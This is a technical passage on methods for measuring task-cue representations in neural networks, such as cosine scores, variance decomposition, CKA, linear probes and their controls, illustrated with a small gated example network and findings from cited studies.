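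Subtracting a mean over many items largely removes this effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), doing so reduced the average cosine between the centres of activity clusters from 0.362 to 0.002 in a language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in an image model. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared patches of the same image and found high raw similarity in most layers. Subtracting the mean revealed that similarity fell sharply, levelled off and later rose.

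A few units can also dominate the cosine similarity score. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions often determined the score in language models, although they did not dominate the models' behaviour to the same degree. A cue could therefore change hundreds of other units and barely affect the score.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the cosine between two averages also depends on how many vectors each contains. If the vectors share a non-zero mean, averaging more of them pushes the cosine towards 1. For two averages of n independent vectors each, the expected cosine is about 1 / (1 + v/n), where v is the squared size of the variation divided by the squared length of the shared mean. With v = 1, it is 0.5 for single vectors and 0.94 for averages of 16. A crossed design keeps the stimulus effects equal in both averages,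 but the interaction between stimulus and cue still shrinks as more stimuli are averaged. Scores from a grid with 4 stimuli are therefore not directly comparable with scores from a grid with 16.

### What follows for the gated and plain networks

These properties affect how much the layer profiles can show. The points below are inferences from the published design, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

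Dense1 in the gated network receives only the cues, so the stimulus cannot influence it. The first layer of the plain network also receives the stimulus, which adds a component that is the same under both cues. As a result, the two networks' scores differ even when computed on the raw inputs. With two sensory and two motor cues, the combined cue vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) for one task and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) after a change of sensory cue, which gives a score of 0.5. Appending the average stimulus, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to both vectors raises the score to 0.6. Part of the difference between the gated and plain networks may therefore come from where the cues enter.

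The stronger finding is that Dense1A and Dense1B respond to different cues. This explanation does not account for it, because both components could have responded to both cues.

The low sensitivity of the later layers is harder to interpret. Dense2 lies between the two gates, so the motor cue can reach it only through Dense1A. If Dense1A's activity doesn't depend on the motor cue, Dense2's can't either. The sensory cue does reach Dense2, because it determines which features pass the first gate. But if Dense2 converts the relevant feature into a common code for "left" and "right", as the response layer of the example network does, its average activity would be the same under both sensory cues, even though its response to many stimuli would change. We would therefore expect a high score both from a layer that has used the cue successfully and from one that never received it.

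The plain network's entanglement is uncertain for a similar reason. The two cues occupy separate entries in the raw cue vector above, yet changing either one gives a score of 0.5. A layer in which half the units followed one cue and half followed the other would have the same moderate scores as a layer in which every unit mixed the two.

Each pair contained one trained and one untrained task, so a difference between them may come partly from the unfamiliar combination of cues. Repeating the measurement on pairs in which the network had learned both tasks would separate this effect from that of the cue change itself.

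### Distances and shares of variance

Distances avoid the baseline problem, because a constant disappears when one vector is subtracted from another. For each stimulus, take the squared distance between the layer's activity under the two cues, and average over stimuli. Then take the squared distance between each pair of stimuli under the same cue, and average over pairs and cues:

cue ratio = average of |a(c, s) − a(c′, s)|² / average of |a(c, s) − a(c, s′)|²

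where c and c′ are different cues, and s and s′ are different stimuli. A ratio of 1 means that changing the cue moves the activity as far as changing the stimulus does. Multiplying every activation by the same number has no effect, because the factor cancels.

In the hidden layer of the example network, the red circle moves from (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 2, 0) when the cue changes, a squared distance of 8. The other three stimuli move equally far. The average squared distance between stimuli is 7.33, so the ratio is 1.09. In the response layer, two stimuli move a squared distance of 8 and two don't move, for an average of 4. The average squared distance between stimuli is 5.33, so the ratio is 0.75. For Dense1 in the gated network, the distance between stimuli would be zero and the ratio undefined, which would at least show that the layer carries no stimulus information.

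With more features, a regression can do the same job. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, measured the distance between a language model's activity for every pair of sentences. For each layer, they then predicted the squared distances from the features on which the sentences differed. Adapted to the example network, the model would be

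squared distance ≈ w₁ (cue differs) + w₂ (colour differs) + w₃ (shape differs)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and no weight may be negative. The researchers found that tense mattered most in layer 5, while the person of the subject ("he" or "I") became significant only from layer 7. The same method could trace a task cue through a network.

Neither the ratio nor this regression separates the cue main effect from the cue-stimulus interaction. Shares of variance do. In a crossed design with equal numbers of trials, the variance of a unit's activity is the exact sum of the variances of its parts:

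total variance = cue + stimulus + cue-stimulus interaction

Unit h1 has an activation of 2 for the two red stimuli under the colour cue and 0 in the other six conditions, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.75. The cue main effect is +0.5 or −0.5, which has a variance of 0.25. Colour and the interaction between cue and colour also contribute 0.25 each, so each of the three accounts for a third of the total variance. For r+, the total variance is 1 and the cue main effect is zero. Colour and shape each account for a quarter of the variance, and their interactions with the cue account for the remaining half.

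The shares for a whole layer come from summing the variances over its units before dividing. In the hidden layer, the cue accounts for 4/15 of the variance, the interaction for 4/15 and the stimulus for 7/15. In the response layer, the cue accounts for none of the variance, and the interaction and the stimulus account for half each. The cosine score missed the cue's effect in the response layer because that effect is entirely in the interaction.

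In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) apply this decomposition to whole populations of neurons, then look for a few directions of activity that capture each part. Their method requires data for every combination of conditions, and unequal numbers of trials distort the result. In their simulation of two neurons, the correlation between the neurons was zero when each of four conditions had 10 data points, but 0.8 when two of the conditions had 100. Averaging the trials within each condition first gives every condition the same weight. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes a study that used the method to divide prefrontal activity between the task, the location of the target and their interaction.

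An artificial network can receive any combination of cues and stimuli, so no condition has to be missing. For the task grid, the decomposition would also include an interaction between the sensory and motor cues. This term would test for entanglement more directly than the cosine score, since it is zero if the effects of the two cues are additive.

A feature can be important even if it explains only a small share of a layer's variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss a network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and made no errors on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the complex one only about 5 per cent. A task cue that explains 5 per cent of the variance could likewise be essential to the network's performance.

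### Comparing whole arrangements of stimuli

Two widely used methods compare how the stimuli are arranged relative to one another. One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between conditions in one layer with those in another layer, a brain region or a theoretical model. Flesch and colleagues used RSA to distinguish grid-like from orthogonal arrangements.

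Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of activity, X and Y, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY contains the dot product of every column of X with every column of Y, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the stimuli have the same arrangement in both tables, apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare two networks or two layers. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that it can also compare two sets of stimuli in a single population. To compare task cues, X can hold a layer's activity under one cue and Y its activity for the same stimuli under the other.

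In the response layer, r+ minus its mean is (1, 1, −1, −1) under the colour cue and (1, −1, 1, −1) under the shape cue. The dot product of these vectors is 0, so CKA is also 0, although the cosine score was 1.0. The hidden layer has a CKA of 25/89, or 0.28, which comes entirely from h5. If changing the cue only adds the same vector to the activity for every stimulus, centring removes this shift and CKA stays at 1, however large the shift is. CKA is therefore sensitive to the cue-stimulus interaction but not to the cue main effect.

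| Measure | Hidden layer | Response layer | Changes if a constant is added to the units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of average activity | 0.11 | 1.00 | yes |
| Average of cosines per stimulus | 0.125 | 0.50 | yes |
| Cue ratio | 1.09 | 0.75 | no |
| Share of cue main effect | 27% | 0% | no |
| Share of cue-stimulus interaction | 27% | 50% | no |
| CKA between cues | 0.28 | 0.00 | no |

CKA scores can be too high or too low when data are scarce. With few stimuli and many units, the simple formula gives a positive value even for unrelated activity. The version that corrects for the number of stimuli gives too low a value when researchers record few neurons. Chun and colleagues show that this underestimate grows with the activity's effective number of dimensions. If two populations have identical arrangements with about 100 effective dimensions, and researchers record 100 neurons from each,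 the expected score is about 0.5 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for the limited numbers of both stimuli and neurons, and allows for the same neurons appearing on both sides of the comparison.

Some error always remains, because Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend a related distance for small samples:

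CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2 S(X, Y)

S(X, Y) is ‖XᵀY‖² divided by the square of the number of stimuli and by the number of units in each table. CKD has an unbiased estimator whose accuracy does not deteriorate as the stimuli become more complex. But CKD is not normalised, so it depends on the scale of the activations. In the response layer CKD² is 2, and doubling every activation would raise it to 32. Layers with different activity levels would need rescaling before they could be compared.

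*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise unrelated to the task can also lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. A few extreme data points can have the same effect, according to Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They propose using only the order of distances, by measuring how often two representations agree on whether data point A is closer to B than to C. When ties are rare, unrelated representations agree half the time, whatever the number of units. Ties are common in the example network, so this baseline would not apply there.

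Different arrangements can also support the same function. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. Rotating all four units' preferred directions together leaves the encoded direction fully recoverable, but the similarity between the activity for two perpendicular directions varies from 0 to 0.5 depending on the rotation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that, for deep linear networks, RSA reliably indicates whether two networks compute the same function only if the type of solution allows a single arrangement.

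This is a serious difficulty when comparing different networks. It matters less when measuring the effect of a cue within one trained network, because the units and weights are the same in both cue conditions.

### Rules for comparing layers

A layer's width affects most of these measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of stimuli. Reporting the highest score from many pairs of layers inflates the result further, so deeper networks look more alike. The researchers' correction is to shuffle the stimuli in one table many times, recompute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. Then

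calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.2, but only 0.2 if τ is 0.5. If the reported figure is the maximum over several layers, each shuffle must also use the maximum over those layers. The correction can change conclusions. Earlier work had found that the representations of language and image models grow more alike as the models become more capable. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

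This shuffle tests whether two arrangements are related. To test whether the cue has an effect, one would instead swap the cue labels at random among repeated presentations of each stimulus. Both tests need enough data. Four stimuli, for example, have only 24 possible orders, which is too few for a useful threshold.

It is safest to use a measure that the baseline doesn't affect, such as the cue ratio or shares of variance. A study that uses the cosine should subtract each layer's mean over many conditions and report the typical cosine between unrelated conditions. It should also compute the cosine for each stimulus before averaging.

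Noise can make the measured distance between two conditions greater than zero even when their true responses are the same. Suppose that 100 units each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that an experimenter averages 30 presentations per condition. Two averages of the same condition will be separated by a squared distance of about 0.07, and doubling the number of units doubles this distance. Measuring the distance between two halves of the data under the same cue gives this noise floor. Alternatively, the experimenter can compute the difference between cues separately in each half and multiply the two differences entry by entry, so that independent noise averages out. The halves must not share noise, which is why *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) left out pairs of images from the same scanner run. In an artificial network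 without noise, repeated presentations give identical responses, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of stimuli and from training.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of a profile is due to training. Random weights also pass on cue information, so even an untrained Dense1 would change with the cue. Jalouzot and colleagues ran this control and found that the importance of each linguistic feature stayed largely constant across the layers of an untrained model, which supports their claim that training produced the peaks. In the comparison of image networks with human brain scans, however, the untrained network matched early visual cortex better than one trained with backpropagation, the standard training method.

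Studies should also report results from several training runs, including the spread as well as the average. Jalouzot and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on 25 further models trained from different random starting points and found the same order of features in all of them. Zhang and colleagues kept the first 50 of 70 runs that reached the required accuracy, so their profiles describe successful networks. They show the average over those runs, which could hide differences between individual plain networks. If some networks responded to the cue mainly in the first layer and others mainly in the third, the average would show a response spread across both layers, even though each network responded mainly in one.

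## Training a probe to read the task from a layer

The cue ratio and the shares of variance measure how much a layer's activity changes when the cue changes. A probe does the reverse and predicts the cue from the activity. Training a probe takes seconds, but the probe can use any difference between the two sets of inputs, including differences unrelated to the task, so the controls take most of the work.

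### The procedure

1. Present every stimulus under every cue and record one layer's activity. Each recording gives a row of numbers, which the experimenter labels with the cue.
2. Divide the rows into a training set and a test set.
3. Fit a classifier to the training set. A linear probe computes score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b and answers "colour" if the score is positive and "shape" if it is negative. Most researchers choose the weights by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and makes the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.
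4. Measure the accuracy on the test set. With two equally frequent cues, guessing gives 50 per cent.
5. Train a new probe for every other layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

A simpler rule is enough for calculations by hand. Subtract the average activity under the shape cue from the average under the colour cue, use the differences as weights, and put the threshold halfway between the two averages. In the hidden layer of the example network, the averages are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5), which gives

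score = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

For every stimulus, the score is 2 under the colour cue and −2 under the shape cue, so the probe makes no errors. Even h1 + h2 would separate the cues, since it is 2 under one and 0 under the other.

No probe can read the task from the response layer better than chance. The activity (r+, r−) is (2, 0) in four of the eight conditions and (0, 2) in the other four, and each pattern occurs twice under each cue, so any probe is right half the time. But the response to the red circle reverses with the cue, so a probe trained and tested only on red circles would identify the task perfectly.

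In a balanced design, if the average activity is the same under both cues, the best weights for a logistic regression probe trained on all stimuli together are zero, however strong the cue-stimulus interaction. The cosine of average activity missed this interaction for a similar reason. Training a separate probe for each kind of stimulus reveals the interaction.

### What to hold out

If a network has no noise and the experimenter randomly splits repeated presentations of the same input between the training and test sets, the test set will contain exact copies of training rows, and the probe can succeed by memorising them.

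A random split can also push accuracy below chance. In a crossed design, each stimulus appears under both cues, which produces pairs of similar rows with opposite labels. If one row of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the stimulus predicts the wrong label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this failure with paired language-model prompts. At layer 8, accuracy was 24 per cent with a random split and 56 per cent when both members of a pair stayed on the same side of the split.

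All presentations of a stimulus, under both cues, should therefore go into the same set. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) applied this principle to symbol sequences by assigning each whole sequence to one set before separating it into positions. In the example network, a probe trained on any three stimuli correctly classifies the cue for the fourth.

A probe trained on the cues "judge the colour" and "judge the shape" should also be tested on new wordings, such as "name the hue" and "name the outline".

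*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that probes can fail such a test badly. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell whether a language model was facing an evaluation or an ordinary user. But evaluation prompts mostly come from benchmarks with rigid layouts, such as multiple choice, while users write freely. Devbunova trained probes on these two kinds of prompt, with 1,076 of each matched for length, and then had another model rewrite user prompts in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten prompts as evaluations, but none of the conversational evaluation prompts. Rewriting user prompts in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

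When the training data paired every context with every format, the error on rewritten prompts fell to 7.2 per cent. However, the training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so a probe that had learned to recognise each collection would also have scored well. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on a fifth collection.

Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), word counts alone predicted the labels of one test set with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A high probe score on such a set is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat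 a text-only classifier by at least 10 percentage points on one of its data sets. But the margin may not carry over to new data. The probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

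### Random labels and the capacity of the probe

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, with the layer supplying little more than the identity of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their probes had to name the part of speech of each word from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in all sentences. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

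selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, which reduced the selectivity to 4.5 points. The extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise the control task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

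The example network shows a weakness of this method. The control task gives each of the four stimuli a random label, with the two labels equally frequent. The stimuli can be split into pairs in three ways, and the best linear probe on the hidden layer gets 7, 7 and 6 of the eight conditions right, an average of 83 per cent. Selectivity is then only 17 points, even though the probe is linear and reads the cue perfectly. The control accuracy is high because the layer also carries information about colour and shape. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection based on experiments in which accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, which makes the control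 task an odd comparison for a linguistic one.

In a crossed design, memorising the stimuli doesn't help a probe read the task cue, because each stimulus appears equally often under both cues. A more suitable control is to shuffle the cue labels within each stimulus, as already recommended for the distance measures. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent control for hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, some of which lead to success. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves that position's success rate, so a probe that has learned only which positions tend to succeed does no better than the control. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

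In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes trained on random labels never exceeded 53 per cent in any layer of three image-and-text models, while the real probes peaked at 99 per cent or more. This rules out memorisation, but random labels do not detect confounds. Devbunova's first probe would probably have passed the same check, because its two sets of prompts really did differ in layout.

A probe can also have too little capacity. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes that predict a reasoning model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activity while it reasons. A linear probe reached 32 per cent accuracy. An attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine many token positions, reached 88 per cent, but only 28 per cent when trained on random labels. The activity therefore contained the information in a form that the linear probe could not extract. *Excess Separability*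 (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe's failure shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked.

### Untrained networks and cues in the input

In the example network, a probe on the raw input would identify the task correctly every time by computing gC − gS. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units generally gives the eight conditions linearly independent activity patterns, so a linear probe can divide the conditions in any way. We should therefore expect perfect accuracy in an early layer even if the network has learned nothing.

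Probes need the untrained-network control as well. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied it to a network that represents molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.) The researchers trained probes on BERT, a language model, and on 100 copies with random weights, and computed

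p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers also carry information about parts of speech, but the test measures the contribution of training, and much of that information is already present in the vectors for individual words.

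One untrained copy of the network is too few for a baseline, because scores vary with the random initialization. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of models of brain recordings, two randomly initialized copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in the worst case they scored 0.857 and 0.741. An apparent gain from training could be due to chance if it is smaller than differences like these.

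These baselines matter most when the input includes the cue. Peck and colleagues' networks never received a cue, so the baselines matter less for them, although even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of earlier objects.

### Does the same probe work for other stimuli?

A probe can decode the cue correctly for every stimulus and still rely on a different signal for each one. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, test for this by training a linear decoder on some conditions and testing it on held-out ones. They average the accuracy over all the ways of choosing the training conditions and call the result cross-condition generalisation performance. If this score is well above chance, they call the decoded variable abstract.

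The hidden layer of the example network passes ordinary decoding and fails a strict version of this test. Train the probe on the two red stimuli only. The average activity is (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) under the colour cue and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) under the shape cue, so the weights give

score = 2h1 − h3 − h4

The red stimuli score 4 under the colour cue and −2 under the shape cue, which puts the threshold at 1. The blue stimuli score 0 under the colour cue because they activate h2, which was inactive during training and has a weight of zero. They score −2 under the shape cue. Both scores are below the threshold, so the probe labels the task "shape" for every blue stimulus and is right half the time.

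Suppose the layer had a sixth unit, with an activation of 2 under the colour cue and 0 under the shape cue, whatever the stimulus. The score becomes 2h1 − h3 − h4 + 2h6 and the threshold moves to 3. The blue stimuli score 4 and −2, and the probe is right in every case.

| Layer | Training stimuli | Test stimuli | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | all four | the same four | 100% |
| Hidden | any three | the fourth | 100% |
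| Hidden | both red | both blue | 50% |
| Hidden, with a sixth unit for the cue | both red | both blue | 100% |
| Response | all four | the same four | 50% |
| Response | red circle | blue triangle | 0% |

The second and third rows differ because any three stimuli include both colours and both shapes, so every gated unit is active at some point in training. A study that reports cross-condition generalisation should therefore state which conditions it left out. Failing the test also doesn't mean the network is defective, since the example network performs both tasks perfectly.

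In the last row, accuracy is zero because changing the cue moves the response to the blue triangle in exactly the opposite direction from the response to the red circle. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) likewise treats a score significantly below chance as a sign that the coding axis has flipped. Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score compares these directions by taking the cosine between the changes that a variable causes in different conditions. In the hidden layer, switching from the shape cue to the colour cue changes the activity by (2, 0, 0, −2, 0) for the red circle and by (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) for the blue triangle, so the cosine is 0. In the response layer, the changes are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so the cosine is −1.

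Bernardi and colleagues applied the cross-condition generalisation test to 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two contexts applied. Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex passed the test just before its neurons responded to the image. In the 900 milliseconds that began shortly after the image appeared, an ordinary decoder read the context from this area with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. The format of the context signal had changed within a single trial, which ordinary decoding did not reveal.

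They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read nearly all of these groupings from the second hidden layer almost perfectly, including the arbitrary ones, but only the two groupings the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test.

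This makes the test a much better guide than ordinary decoding to what training has organised in a layer, but how strict the test is depends on the conditions chosen. If every stimulus in an experiment shares the same cue wording, a probe that relies on the wording will generalise across all of them.

### Reading a curve across layers

When probe accuracy rises with depth, the network may only have put existing information into a form that the probe can read. This must be the explanation in a network that receives the cue only at its input and passes activity only from each layer to the next, because a later layer cannot contain more information about the cue than an earlier one. Jiang found signs of this in the first layer of one small network, where a nonlinear probe beat the linear one by about 6 percentage points. In layers where the variable was fully readable, the gap was never more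 than 0.75 points.

A language model is different because attention can bring information to a token from elsewhere in the prompt. A rise in probe accuracy at the last token may mean that the task information has just arrived there. Averaging activity over all tokens would hide this, since the average includes activity at the cue's own tokens.

The height of a plateau can be informative too. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) used a problem with six possible states, three even and three odd. From about the second layer, the probes for some models gave the correct state a probability of one third. That is twice chance, and what we would expect if the layer encoded only whether the state was odd or even. In Zhang and colleagues' grid of four tasks, a probe that could read only the sensory cue would level off at 50 per cent, because two tasks share each sensory cue.

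The shape of the curve also depends on what the network has to compute. Jiang trained four-layer networks of several architectures on the same set of problems and probed each layer for the correct answer at that point in the sequence. One problem was parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Another was the nesting depth of brackets, which has 11 possible values. To compare them, Jiang corrected for chance:

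corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table gives averages over four training runs. Transformers use attention, Mamba is a newer design that updates a running state, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Problem | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
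| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every architecture, parity becomes fully readable only in the last layer. Bracket nesting depth is fully readable from the start in the Transformer and one layer later in the other architectures. Testing only one of these problems could make its curve look like a fixed property of the architecture. Nesting depth is readable early partly because it is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that encodes those counts. A cue in the input is just as easy to read from an early layer.

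Jiang presents this pattern as an observation, not a general law. An attempt to predict the curves for three new problems failed on all three. Results also varied widely across individual runs. At layer 2, the Transformer's corrected accuracy on parity ranged from 0.27 to 0.95.

In a more controlled comparison, Jiang changed only the training target. Some networks learned to report the type of the innermost open bracket and others to report the nesting depth, and Jiang probed both groups for the bracket type. At layer 2 of the Transformer, accuracy was 96 per cent in the first group and 54 per cent in the second; guessing would give 50. Jiang did not find this difference in models with 1.4 billion parameters when comparing them at equal task accuracy. An earlier comparison at that scale had suggested a difference between architectures, but only because one model had learned the task better.

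The ranking of two layers can depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). They suggest that the probe relied on word identity when reading the first layer, which is closer to the input.

Naming a single "best layer" is riskier still. On the bracket problem, two to four consecutive layers reached exactly 100 per cent accuracy, so the choice among them was arbitrary and changed between training runs. Jiang's rule is to take the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum. The probe's settings can also distort the accuracy curve. At one layer, too strong a penalty on large weights cut accuracy from 98 to 42 per cent, with no change in the network.

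## Scoring individual units for sensitivity to the cue

A successful probe shows that a layer encodes the task, but the probe may leave out many of the units that encode it. To find all the cue-sensitive units, researchers score each unit separately. The common scores give different results for some units because they measure different effects of the cue.

### Mean differences and analysis of variance

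The simplest score is the difference between a unit's mean activation under the two cues, divided by its typical spread:

scaled difference = (mean under colour cue − mean under shape cue) / √((V₁ + V₂) / 2)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the unit's activation under each cue. Without the division, units with large activations would score highest even if the cue hardly affected them. Unit h1 has means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1 and 0, so its score is 1 / √0.5 = 1.41. Units h3 and h4 score −1.41. Unit h5 scores 0 because the cue has no effect on it. The response unit r+ also scores 0, even though the cue reverses it for two of the four stimuli.

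The score is infinite for a unit that copies the cue, such as the sixth unit added in the discussion of probes, because its spread under each cue is zero. Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *The Effect of Attention on Contrast Response Functions in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used |AUROC − 0.5|, which avoids this problem. It is 0.5 for the copying unit, 0.25 for h1 to h4, and 0 for h5 and r+. Taking the absolute value hides whether the cue raises or lowers the activation.

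A two-way analysis of variance also detects r+. It compares the cue, stimulus and interaction parts of a unit's variance with the noise:

F = mean square of the effect / mean square of the noise

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of values that are free to vary. Suppose every unit had noise with a standard deviation of 1 and each of the eight conditions appeared 10 times. For h1, F would be about 21 for the cue and 8 for the interaction. For r+, F would be about 1 (the chance level) for the cue and 14 for the interaction. Values above roughly 4 for the cue and 2.7 for the interaction are significant at the 0.05 level.

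F measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With 20 presentations per condition, F for the cue in h1 would rise to about 41, but the cue would still account for one third of the unit's variance. In a network without noise, F is undefined and only the shares of variance are useful.

### Fractional task variance

Another score ignores the mean and compares how strongly a unit responds to the stimuli in each task:

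fractional task variance = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A is the variance of the unit's activation across stimuli in task A, and V_B is the same for task B. The score is 1 if the activation varies across stimuli only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

| Unit | Scaled difference | Share of cue main effect | Share of interaction | Fractional task variance | Best accuracy from this unit alone |
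|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 1.41 | 33% | 33% | 1 | 75% |
| h3, h4 | −1.41 | 33% | 33% | −1 | 75% |
| h5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| r+ | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Copy of the cue | infinite | 100% | 0% | undefined | 100% |

Fractional task variance clearly identifies the gated units, but like the scaled difference, it does not distinguish h5 from r+. The copying unit has no variance within either task, so its score is 0/0. Fractional task variance therefore measures a unit's involvement in a task, not whether the unit encodes the cue. Researchers who used it alone would discard the units that carry the cue most directly.

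### Twenty tasks in one network

Neuroscientists devised fractional task variance to analyse recurrent networks that each learned 20 tasks. In some tasks the network had to choose the stronger of two stimuli. In others it had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus or remember a stimulus through a delay. The standard network had 256 recurrent units and a separate rule input for each task. The current task's rule input stayed on throughout the trial.

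For each unit, the researchers computed the variance in every task and divided these values by the largest one. A clustering algorithm then sorted the units into about 15 clusters, each involved in its own subset of tasks. The researchers silenced one cluster at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero. They identified one cluster specialised for responding in the opposite direction, and two that served decisions about the first and second types of sensory input.

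Two of the 20 tasks resemble the choice between colour and shape. The stimuli differed in strength on two sensory inputs, and the rule determined which input counted. A network that ignored the rule and added the two inputs would still score close to 75 per cent, so the researchers trained these tasks five times as often as the others. Most units fell into three groups: those involved in the first task, those involved in the second, and those equally involved in both. Silencing the first group made the network fail the first task but did not affect its performance on the others. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The rule input for the second task had strong negative weights to the first group, just as gS has negative weights to h1 and h2.

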